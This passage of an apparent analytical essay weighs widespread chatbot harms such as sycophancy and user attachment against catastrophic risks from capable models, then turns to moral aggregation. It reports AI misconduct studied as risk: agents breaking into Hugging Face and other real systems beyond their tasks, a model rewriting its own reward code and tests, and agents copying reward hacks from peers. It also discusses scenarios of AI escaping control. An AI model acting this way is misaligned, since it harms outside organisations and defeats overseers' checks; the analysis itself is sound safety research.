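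Schaeffer and colleagues' more important objection is to the baseline that Jiang and colleagues used. Jiang and colleagues scored how similar two answers were and treated scores above 0.8 as a sign of convergence. They compared these scores with those for answers to unrelated questions, which had a median similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to the same question will resemble each other even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median of about 0.7 for such pairs, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Answers in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. Without a sample of human answers, nobody can tell how unusual that is, since many people would also compare time to a river.

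Schaeffer and colleagues got more varied answers just by changing the prompt, so the remedy may be easier than changing how developers train models, which Jiang and colleagues concluded was necessary. Changing the prompt helps users who think to ask for variety, but most will presumably see the default answers.

There is less evidence that people's own language is converging. Jakesch and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who wrote with automatic suggestions produced shorter and more predictable texts, but this doesn't show whether people write or speak more alike after they stop using the suggestions. Comparing chatbot users with people who avoid chatbots is becoming difficult because, as Budak points out, those who avoid them still read AI-generated text online.

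Some of the text that models write ends up in the training data for later models. Suppose human writing is evenly split between two views, and each new model favours one view by 2 percentage points more than its training data does. The first model's output is then 52% in favour of that view. If 30% of the next model's data comes from the first model and the rest from people, that data is 50.6% in favour and the second model's output is 52.6% in favour. Over later models, the share levels off at about 52.9%. With no human text, it would grow by 2 points with each new model, and it would also grow if people began to write like the models. Companies select and filter their data, so the strength of this loop is hard to judge. The Decoder suggests that something like it may explain why Grok often leans left despite its owner's politics, since its developer may have trained it on other chatbots'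 outputs.

### Is a shared chatbot worse than what it replaces?

A widely used source can spread corrections as well as errors. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* raises the hope that consistently objective AI advice could make societies fairer where stereotypes have led to discrimination. Similarly, a model that treated job applicants equally would be an improvement on the employers in the old hiring experiments who did not.

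For this to work, the model has to be right and people have to believe it. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36% of four leading chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. People can also dismiss a correction they dislike. Participants in *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking* expected an automated fact checker to be right about 70% of the time, so they could easily disregard it. Their earlier views strongly affected how much they still believed a false claim after the correction.

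A slightly biased chatbot probably sways each user less than a partisan news channel sways each viewer, but it can shift average opinion more. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the arrival of Fox News in 1996 persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican, far more than a 52% slant seems likely to achieve. However, viewers can choose between channels that lean in different directions. Suppose half of a town watches a channel that moves them 5 points to the left, and the other half watches one that moves them 5 points to the right. The town becomes more divided, but its average opinion stays the same. If everyone switches to a chatbot that moves them 1 point to the left, each person is less misled, but the average shifts to the left, which could change the result of a close local vote.

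## When does capability matter more than reach?

Most of the harms discussed so far require a large audience. Capability matters more than reach for harms that a single copy of a capable model can cause, even before the public has used it. Several incidents in 2026 made this danger less hypothetical. Capability and reach are still hard to separate, because people trust more capable models with more, and a company can run thousands of copies of a model that has no public users.

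### Why start with capability?

Trial and error is a poor way to manage harms when the first serious error may be permanent. When OpenAI withdrew its flattering update in April 2025, some people may already have acted on bad advice, but the company could learn from the mistake and try again. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can't recall them. If a model helps someone make a dangerous virus, withdrawing the model won't stop the virus from spreading.

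Reach also tends to give more warning than capability does. A company can watch its audience grow from month to month, but a model's capability can jump from one version to the next. The developer then runs the new version on its own computers before any customer sees it.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They still tried to get a passing score,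 and broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. They recognised that the break-in was unethical and outside their task.

About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public uses, though these copies ran without some of its usual safeguards. A study of ordinary ChatGPT conversations could not have revealed the research model's behaviour, because the public never talked to it. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read the records, and those agents made mistakes, so the account of the motives is less certain than the account of the attack.

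How often a model fails is a poor guide to the danger when a single failure can do serious harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Four flattering replies among that many transcripts would not matter, but these four break-ins do because each affected a real organisation.

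In most of those transcripts, the model also had no opportunity to break into anything. AISI, the British government institute, deliberately allowed internet access in a separate security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of the test's 43 runs.

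A capable model can be dangerous without being misaligned. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The researchers wanted to know what the models could do, so the discovery is evidence of capability and not of misalignment. The companies did not name the algorithms and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and moved up the replacement of their own systems to the first half of 2027.

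If a method for breaking a common cryptographic algorithm leaked, one person could use it against everybody who relied on that algorithm. The model wouldn't need many users for the harm to be widespread, because many people already use the algorithm. This would be another common-cause failure, and part of the damage could be permanent. Someone who had stored other people's encrypted messages might be able to read them years later, and updating the software would not make those messages secret again.

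### How much does limited capability protect us now?

None of these incidents was a catastrophe, and evaluators still thought in the autumn of 2026 that the risk of one was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's report. But if they are right, the main protection will weaken as models become more capable, unless safeguards and training also improve.

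There may not be much time for that. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the risk from models that speed up AI research. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for this review. It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low in July, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Assessments of catastrophic risk also tend to focus on what happens inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misalignment is more likely to cause a catastrophe through the company's own use of its models than through outside use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Because both reports are about catastrophes, their focus is not evidence that everyday harms to the public matter less.

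The case for putting capability first therefore depends more on judgement than on measurement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A company can roughly count its model's sycophantic replies, but it can't use counting to estimate the risk of a catastrophe that hasn't happened. The lack of measurement makes it harder to show that capability deserves priority, but also makes an estimate of low risk less reassuring.

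### Can a better model do more harm?

A more capable model usually makes fewer mistakes, but people may also check its answers less. Suppose a chatbot gives bad tax advice in 1% of its answers, and 20% of users follow its advice without checking. Two answers in every thousand lead someone into a harmful mistake. A better model gives bad advice in 0.5% of its answers, but 60% of users follow it without checking, so the number rises to three in a thousand. The better model's good advice also helps more people, so its users may still be better off overall.

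It is unclear how often this happens, because it depends on whether people adjust their trust as a model's reliability changes. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants failed to discount extra flattery, which suggests that people are slow to adjust their trust when a model changes. As models become more capable, they also seem to stop making simple factual errors sooner than they stop flattering users. A user who has found a model right about fifty facts may then trust what it says about a quarrel with his brother.

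Delegation removes another check. If a chatbot praises a man's plan to put his savings into his cousin's restaurant, he still has to transfer the money himself, and he may have second thoughts or ask his wife first. An agent with access to his bank account could make the transfer before he does either. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so a second model may not catch the mistake.

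Capability does not make every mass harm worse, though. A model's size, for example, adds less to its persuasiveness than its later training does.

### Many copies and no users

The agents that attacked Hugging Face hardly talked to people, so they had almost no reach, but their number mattered. Wijk and colleagues found that the group achieved things that similar agents probably could not have achieved alone, often because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model risks a common-cause failure, much as it would if the model served thousands of users. The copies can also cooperate, which makes the group more capable than any single copy.

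Agents can also learn bad behaviour from one another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 agents, all copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent worked on a programming problem for five rounds and could see six neighbours' code from the previous round. One of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it, and the instructions forbade tricks to get past it. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did.

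Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, while the rest cheated 2% of the time. In networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of ordinary agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, or about 57 of the 191 in each network. The share reached only 12% when the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test.

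Some of the gap between 44% and 2% may have other causes. For example, agents also cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. But Vaid's smaller experiments, which controlled what each agent saw, support the same conclusion. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, while 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat pass the tests then cheated themselves. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 34% of the agents who saw one copied it.

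When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a teammate's accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Every task was a programming problem, so we don't know whether agents would copy other kinds of misconduct as readily.

Even so, a developer who tests one agent at a time could badly underestimate how much a large group will cheat. If 1,000 agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, about 70 would cheat, and the number would rarely be far from that. If they can see one another's work, a few early cheats could lead hundreds of others to cheat. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* argues that an AI with mostly harmless motives before release could develop dangerous ones during use, and that this is the most plausible way for AI systems to become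 consistently hostile in the near future. Vaid's agents copied a shortcut, which is much less than acquiring a hostile goal, but they did so without any change to their weights.

### Is flattery an early form of something worse?

A chatbot that gushes over a bad poem and an agent that cheats on a test may both have learned in training to seek a good score instead of doing what people wanted. If so, the everyday faults of popular chatbots could be early, mild forms of much more serious ones, and research on flattery would also help prevent catastrophes.

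In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained an experimental Anthropic model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious cheating. The model began by agreeing with users' political views and went on to falsify a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. The researchers then gave the model access to a mock version of the code that calculated its reward, and it rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 trials. In seven of those trials, it also altered the tests that might have exposed the change. A model that had not been trained on these tasks never rewrote the code in 100,000 trials.

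The experiment showed that milder cheating can lead to more serious cheating that was never rewarded. It did not show that flattery alone is enough, because the training also rewarded the steps in between. The model is very old by current standards, and the researchers built the tasks to make cheating easy. When they later trained the model not to flatter, it tampered with its reward less often but did not stop.

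The more recent *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026) looked for the suspected cause directly. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. In an invented example, a model might learn that users like short answers and the grader likes long ones, and the researchers would check which kind it wrote. Later versions sided with the grader more often, so this training had apparently made the model more eager to please whoever scored it. The run included no safety training, so released models may behave differently.

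The Hugging Face attack fits this explanation, since the agents put great effort into getting a passing score. But other evidence suggests that flattery has several causes. Bhattacharjee and colleagues made models agree inappropriately more often without further training, by placing a profile of the user before the question. Claude models also still flatter some users, although Claude Opus 5.5 refused to copy cheats. This only weakly suggests that a model can flatter without cheating, because the measurements come from different versions of Claude.

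If flattery and serious cheating do share a cause, a better reward signal should reduce both. If a chatbot suddenly starts flattering its users more, that could also be a sign that something in its training encourages worse behaviour. But training away the flattery would not necessarily remove the worse behaviour. A developer could train a model on honest reviews of poems until it stopped overpraising them, and leave its tendency to please the grader unchanged. The developer would then have lost a useful warning sign.

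Even if flattery and dangerous behavior had the same cause, a very flattering model would not necessarily be a very dangerous one. A small model might flatter everybody but be unable to break into anything, while a highly capable model that seldom flatters might still cheat when a task is impossible.

### Could a catastrophe come gradually?

Some researchers think catastrophe could come from widespread reliance on AI rather than from a sudden event caused by a capable model. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that machine learning is best at achieving goals we can measure, which are often not quite the goals we have. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade someone than to help them work out what is true. He suggested that as such systems take over more decisions, people could gradually lose the ability to notice and correct problems.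 A chatbot that learns from thumbs-up clicks is a small example of the same mismatch between measured and intended goals.

Christiano also described a faster ending, in which AI systems that have learned to seek influence fail together during a crisis such as a war or a natural disaster. By then, society would depend on them too heavily to recover.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people as well as they do partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Neither can ignore what people want. If AI does most of the work, that pressure weakens. Laws might not fix the problem, because companies with few employees could lobby a government that no longer depends on income tax. People in general could lose influence over their own future even if every model did what its user asked, so the cause could be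 reach and capability without misalignment in the sense used here.

The economist Robin Hanson criticised Christiano's argument in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He argued that economic research on hiring people to act for others gives little reason to expect much greater losses when the person hired is cleverer than the employer. Many people already hire lawyers and doctors who know far more than they do. Carlier and Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020) that this research doesn't contradict Christiano but isn't very informative, because its models rarely cover an agent far more capable than its employer.

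Another objection to both forms of the argument is that people would still own companies and vote, and could ask their own AI advisers to warn them if they were losing control. That could be a strong defence, but only if the advisers were honest. A sycophantic adviser would tend to tell a nervous owner that he was still in control, and if millions of people used the same adviser, they would all miss the warning. On this view, a fault that looks trivial in any one conversation could weaken society's ability to correct larger faults.

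The chatbot studies provide almost no evidence either way. Sharma and colleagues also used the word "disempowerment", but they measured distorted beliefs and choices in single conversations, not how much influence whole populations have. We can't infer from small average effects on loneliness or political opinion whether a hospital could still function without its AI systems. Researchers could study that more directly by switching such systems off for a day in a planned exercise and seeing which tasks the staff could still do.

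## How should reach be weighed against capability?

A developer with money for one more safety project could make a popular chatbot less likely to foster attachment, or could make it harder for a powerful agent to escape from a test. Either could be the better choice on reasonable assumptions. The choice depends mostly on how many people a catastrophe would kill, how much of the everyday harm chatbots actually cause, and how much difference one more project would make. It also depends on whether enough small harms can outweigh a few terrible ones, a moral question that experiments can't settle.

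### Two failures compared

Suppose that in one failure, some of a chatbot's billion users become so attached to it that the rest of their lives suffers. In the other, an unreleased agent breaks out of a test and cuts off electricity and water across several countries.

The chatbot and the agent could have similar expected harm. But the chatbot does roughly the same harm every year, while the agent will probably do none in any given year but might kill a million people at once. Severity needs to be considered separately from expected harm, because a country can cope with a steady loss that would overwhelm it if it came in a week.

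Failures driven by capability are usually worse than those driven by reach because they are harder to reverse. A blackout caused by a capable model can kill people, and those deaths are permanent. A man who is too attached to a chatbot may recover once the company changes it or his friends draw him back, though some losses, such as a suicide, are permanent too.

How soon people notice a failure matters only relative to how quickly the harm grows. A blackout would be obvious within minutes, but by then it might be too late to stop the agent. Attachment develops over months, and the company may mistake an attached user for a satisfied customer. Companies also can't rely on forecasts to decide what to watch for. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the harms of sycophancy surprised most observers,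 while the AI manipulation of elections that many people had predicted did not materialise.

Researchers can more easily tell whether their work is reducing a failure when it is common, because they can count it before and after a change. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that after the October 2025 update, ChatGPT followed OpenAI's rules in 92% of replies to test prompts about psychosis, up from 27%. For suicide, the figure rose from 77% to 91%. Replies that broke the rules therefore fell by 89% and 61%, although this does not show that users were any healthier. Nobody can make the same comparison for a catastrophe that has never happened, but developers can test parts of their defences, such as whether an agent can escape its isolated environment.

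It also matters who already works on each problem. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compared the vocabulary of AI safety papers with that of AI ethics papers. Concerns such as racial disparity and facial recognition appeared almost only in the ethics papers, while most methods for examining a model's inner workings and monitoring its written reasoning appeared almost only in the safety papers. Attachment to chatbots doesn't clearly belong to either field, and much of the research on it has come from psychologists, business schools and the chatbot companies.

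Companies probably have weaker commercial incentives to prevent attachment than to prevent most accidents. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), also by Narayanan and Kapoor, contrasts transport with social media. People can usually trace the harm from a vehicle failure to the product, which immediately damages the maker's reputation, but they can seldom trace harm from social media to the company, and researchers still dispute how much harm there is. Attachment resembles the social media case, and attached users are also good customers. In November 2025, weeks after publishing its estimate of how many users were attached to ChatGPT, OpenAI made the chatbot warmer and more conversational, according to Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025).

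Lawsuits push the other way. OpenAI reports that a court has grouped several mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding. But the threat of being sued is a poor safeguard against the worst outcomes, because a company that would go bankrupt after causing a thousand deaths has no further financial reason to avoid causing a million.

### A break-even calculation

We can compare the two failures by counting the years of healthy life that each destroys. Suppose the chatbot has a billion users and 0.15% of them, or 1.5 million people, are heavily attached, in line with OpenAI's weekly estimate. Suppose also that a better design would have prevented the attachment in a tenth of them, or 150,000 people, and that each of those people loses 0.05 of a healthy year annually, or about 18 days. The total is 7,500 years of healthy life lost annually. We assumed the tenth and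 the 0.05 to make the calculation possible, and no study supports either figure.

Now suppose the catastrophe would kill a million people who would each have lived another 40 years, which is a loss of 40 million life-years. If p is the annual probability of the catastrophe, the expected harms are equal when

p × 40,000,000 = 7,500

so p is about 0.00019, or 1 in 5,300. If the catastrophe is more likely than that, it does more expected harm than the attachment. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

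| Assumption changed | Life-years lost to attachment each year | Life-years lost in the catastrophe | Equal at an annual probability of |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,500 | 40 million | 1 in 5,300 |
| The chatbot has 1.2 billion users | 9,000 | 40 million | 1 in 4,400 |
| Its design causes 1% of the attachment | 750 | 40 million | 1 in 53,000 |
| Its design causes half of the attachment | 37,500 | 40 million | 1 in 1,100 |
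| Each person affected loses 0.2 of a year | 30,000 | 40 million | 1 in 1,300 |
| The catastrophe kills 10,000 people | 7,500 | 400,000 | 1 in 53 |
| The catastrophe kills a billion people | 7,500 | 40 billion | 1 in 5.3 million |

The number of users, the figure companies publish most often, hardly affects the answer. How much of users' attachment the chatbot causes matters much more, and present evidence fits anything from a very small share to most of it. The size of the catastrophe matters most. Someone who imagines ten thousand deaths and someone who imagines a billion will disagree about priorities even if they agree on every fact about chatbots.

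*AI as Normal Technology* objects to this way of reasoning. A probability can rest on a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or on an exact model, as in poker. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI catastrophes have neither, so estimates are personal judgements that often differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning the true risk might be zero and further research could show whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

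A break-even figure avoids part of this objection because people only have to judge whether the annual risk is above or below 1 in 5,300, not estimate it exactly. But it doesn't help those who can't say whether the risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million, and many people may honestly be in that position.

### What would one more project change?

Marginal value, which is how much harm one more researcher or dollar would prevent, is a better guide than total harm to where to put the next researcher. Knowing the total harm from each failure would not be enough, because a large problem may already have nearly everyone who can usefully work on it.

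Suppose doubling the number of researchers on a problem always reduces the remaining harm by 10%. One more researcher then prevents about 0.15 × H/n of harm a year, where H is the annual harm and n is the number of researchers already working on the problem. (The 0.15 is ln(1/0.9)/ln 2.) If attachment causes the loss of 7,500 life-years a year and 50 people study it, one more would save about 23 life-years a year.

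Suppose the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, which makes its expected harm 40,000 life-years a year, and 1,000 people work on preventing it. One more person would save about 6 life-years a year. The attachment research would then be the better choice, even though the catastrophe does more than five times as much expected harm. If only 100 people were working on the catastrophe, one more would save about 61, and working on the catastrophe would be the better choice.

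The assumption that research is equally productive on both problems may well be wrong. Some reach-driven faults need a decision more than they need research. After OpenAI decided to withdraw its flattering update, it restored the earlier version in about a day. If a company knows how to make its chatbot less engaging but doesn't want to, a journalist or a regulator might have far more effect than another paper. Research on catastrophes may also have to come years before the danger, because it is much less useful afterwards.

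Comparing projects by their marginal value also makes the comparison less dependent on the total risk of catastrophe. Suppose a $2 million trial would show companies how to reduce the attachment they cause by 1%, saving 75 life-years a year. A security project with the same budget would do as much good if it lowered the annual chance of the million-death catastrophe by 1 in 530,000. Nobody could measure such a small change, so the case for the project would rest on an argument about how attacks happen. But a good project could plausibly achieve it, which is why people who take catastrophes seriously are often willing to fund work they can't measure.

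Narayanan and Kapoor think too much safety research focuses on harmful capabilities, and too little on what happens once people have access to them. For example, they say researchers know very little about how attackers actually use AI. If they are right, further studies of real use could be very valuable, even to someone who worries mainly about catastrophes.

Efforts to reduce the risks from reach and from capability compete most for resources that could serve either purpose, such as a foundation's money or the last week of testing before a release. Not every choice involves this trade-off. For example, a psychologist who studies loneliness can't easily switch to protecting model weights from thieves.

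### Can small harms outweigh a death?

The break-even calculation counted only 150,000 people. If each of the chatbot's billion users also loses 0.0001 of a healthy year, or about 53 minutes, through slightly worse decisions and moods, that adds 100,000 life-years, 13 times the loss from attachment. This added loss alone would equal the expected loss from the million-death catastrophe at an annual probability of 1 in 400. Moral philosophers call the question of whether to count such small losses the problem of aggregation, and the answer could matter more than anything we learn about attachment.

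Derek Parfit argued that it is a mistake to ignore very small effects on very many people. In his example, a thousand torturers each have one victim. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times, and although no single turn makes a noticeable difference, the victim ends up in severe pain. The torturers then rewire their machines so that each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

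These "harmless torturers" clearly act wrongly. In a talk near the end of his life, Parfit offered two explanations. On the many-acts view, each torturer's act is wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause great pain. On the single-act view, each act is wrong because it causes a large total amount of pain, even if that pain is spread thinly across many people. Parfit expected most people to find the many-acts view more plausible, but he thought it important that we can also appeal to the effects of a single act.

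The choice between these explanations matters for chatbots. If a chatbot slightly encourages a woman to stay at home, evening after evening, these small effects may together leave her much worse off, which is why they matter on the many-acts view. But if one faulty update makes a billion people lose an hour each and does nothing more, nobody ends up badly off, so the update is a great wrong only on the single-act view. Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that we should not ignore tiny effects on large numbers of people, but finds his main arguments for this highly questionable, including his claim that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice.

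T. M. Scanlon's transmitter room example, from *What We Owe to Each Other*, supports the opposite conclusion. Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. We can free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching, because no viewer would lose anything comparable to what Jones is suffering. Bertram (2006), who quotes the example in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubts that most people would agree, which weakens the example because it relies on the answer seeming obvious.

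*Comparing Harms* (Norcross, 1997) defends full aggregation, the view that enough small harms can outweigh any large one. It starts with comparisons that few people would dispute. A vast number of mild headaches is worse than one sprained ankle, and a large number of sprained ankles is worse than one broken ankle. The comparisons continue through increasingly bad injuries until some number of mutilations is worse than one death. If "worse than" is transitive (so that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, A is worse than C), then some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

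To avoid this conclusion, someone would have to reject transitivity or hold that, at some point in the chain, one case of an injury is worse than any number of cases of a slightly milder one. Norcross finds both options implausible. He adds that most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would save many lives, but few people think the country is obliged to impose one, even though the main benefit of driving faster is convenience.

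One reply to the speed-limit argument is that the people who save time by driving faster are mostly the same people who bear the risk, whereas Jones gains nothing from the match. Chatbot users who understand the risks are like the drivers, while people who die in a blackout caused by an agent they never used are more like Jones. This suggests that a company should be more reluctant to impose a given risk on outsiders than on informed customers.

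Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, takes a middle position known as limited aggregation. He wants to explain why many of us would save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but would save that one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. As *On Limited Aggregation* sets out his principle, everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim to help, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they are to begin with. A claim counts only if it is strong enough relative to the strongest claim it competes with. We should add up the claims that count and help the side with the larger total.

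Limited aggregation fits most people's reactions better than either extreme. Hart points out that full aggregation would have the same consequences even if the small costs were fleeting itches. But Voorhoeve's principle needs a rule for when one harm is close enough to another to count, and Norcross's chain of injuries makes any such rule look arbitrary.

Suppose a company finds two faults in its chatbot and has to choose which to fix first. One takes an hour of healthy life from each of a billion users, a total of about 114,000 life-years. The other takes 20 years from each of 3,000 of those users, a total of 60,000. Norcross's view and Parfit's single-act view both favour fixing the widespread fault. Parfit's many-acts view doesn't settle the choice, since nobody loses more than an hour to the widespread fault. Scanlon's reasoning favours helping the 3,000, however many other users there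 are. Voorhoeve's principle presumably does too, because an hour is so little compared with 20 years. But if the widespread fault took five years from each of 100,000 people, Voorhoeve could count their claims and favour fixing that fault first.

The way a harm is distributed can therefore matter as much as its total. In the break-even calculation, 150,000 attached users lose 18 days each. The same total of 7,500 life-years would be lost if 1,500 of them lost five years each and the rest lost nothing. The two cases are equally bad on Norcross's view, but on Voorhoeve's, the 1,500 would have much stronger claims than the 150,000 when weighed against people who might die in a catastrophe.

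Supporters of limited aggregation also disagree about whether to judge an uncertain harm by each person's risk beforehand or by what the victims would lose. If a catastrophe has a 1 in 5,300 chance of killing a million of the world's eight billion people, each person faces a risk of about 1 in 43 million, which is equivalent to losing 30 seconds of life. By that measure, nobody has a strong claim to protection. But if the catastrophe happens, a million people will each lose decades. On all these views, severe harm to a few thousand users matters a great deal, so evidence of such harm is the least disputed reason to fix a reach-driven fault.

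### Who thinks what should come first?

Some people think preventing catastrophe should come before everything else. Connor Leahy, a prominent advocate of limits on AI, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that halting work on superintelligent AI matters more than anything else (transcript on openparliament.ca). *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces this tradition to two writers. Nick Bostrom argued that superintelligent AI could turn out so well or so badly that alignment research has to come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and cause our extinction.

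Parfit was concerned about tiny harms, but he ended the same talk by saying that what now matters most is how we respond to risks to humanity's survival. He reasoned that human history may be only just beginning, so extinction would prevent a vast number of good lives. Someone who accepts that reasoning will count extinction as a far greater loss than the eight billion immediate deaths, and will conclude that almost any measurable risk of it outweighs attachment to chatbots.

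Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) accepts that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks, but argues that researchers with limited resources should address more urgent, present harms first. It also cites evidence that progress in AI had slowed. That argument is weaker now, since agents were breaking into real companies' systems a year later. The point about limited resources still holds, and present harms are easier to study.

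Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They argue that a long chain of causes links a new capability to its effect on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when a company develops it. Companies, governments and users therefore have many chances to intervene. They expect that a system will have to perform well on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones, so an agent that took instructions dangerously literally would fail early and its makers would redesign it. They consider problems such as inequality, concentrated power and the erosion of trust far more important than catastrophic misalignment.

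The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with the claim that risks arise only in deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the agents and never intended to release most of them. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running thousands of agents with a route to the internet is a kind of deployment, and that the models' isolation failed as much as the models did. They could add that the agents failed a test, as their theory predicts, and that nobody died. But a more capable group of agents might have done irreparable damage in the same test, and failing during testing would not have prevented that harm.

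The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) acknowledges that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. It still favours stronger defences over restrictions on models. For example, it proposes helping hospitals and schools find flaws in their software, and having suppliers screen orders for synthetic biological materials. It argues that restrictions would gain only a few months, since freely available models are not far behind the best ones.

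*AI safety is not a model property* (2024) argued that safety depends on the setting in which people use a model. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email can't determine whether the email is for marketing or fraud. But the essay was mainly about misuse, and accepted that studying models makes sense when the worry is people relying on flawed advice. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Sycophancy seems to need both kinds. A company can train the model to flatter less, and also decide whether the chatbot remembers its users or shows them a warning after three hours of use.

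Other researchers would rather not rank the two kinds of harm. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that a field limited to future catastrophes would automatically give low priority to projects on present harms and exclude the experts who understand them. Companies could then talk about safety while resisting rules on the products they already sell. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* identifies several problems that researchers from both fields could work on together.

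This approach is most convincing where one piece of work serves both purposes. Research on reward signals might reduce both flattery and cheating by agents, if the two share a cause. A better alignment audit could test for either. But some work serves only one purpose, such as protecting model weights from theft or testing how warmer and colder chatbots affect lonely users. Classing both projects as AI safety doesn't help a foundation choose between them.

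Some policies reduce one danger by increasing the other. If governments allowed only a few companies to build powerful models, they could watch those companies more closely. But *AI as Normal Technology* warns that when many products depend on the same model, an attacker can exploit one weakness in all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Each company would also have more users, which would raise the risk of common-cause failure. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend starting with measures that help whichever side is right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

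### An order of questions

Someone setting priorities could ask the following questions in order. The question about irreversible harm comes first because a mistake there leaves no chance to try again.

1. Could one failure do severe harm that nobody could undo? If so, put basic protection in place before the model runs, even inside the company, and keep that work out of competition with everything else.
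2. Would the danger remain if the model had only a hundred users? If it would, act before release. If it wouldn't, concentrate on the default model and on how people use it.
3. How much worse off are people than they would be with a version that lacked the fault? Use a range instead of a single figure, and check whether the decision changes anywhere within it.
4. Who bears the harm? Find out whether it is a little for everybody or a great deal for a few, and whether the victims are users who accepted the risk.
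5. Would someone notice in time to prevent most of the damage? If not, pay for monitoring before paying for a remedy.
6. What would happen without the extra researcher or dollar? If the company would fix the fault anyway, spend the money elsewhere. If it knows the remedy but profits from the fault, pressure may achieve more than research.
7. Which uncertain answer would change the decision? If it is the share of attachment that chatbots cause, a six-month randomised trial may be worth more than either of the projects under consideration.

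## How should a widely used model be audited?

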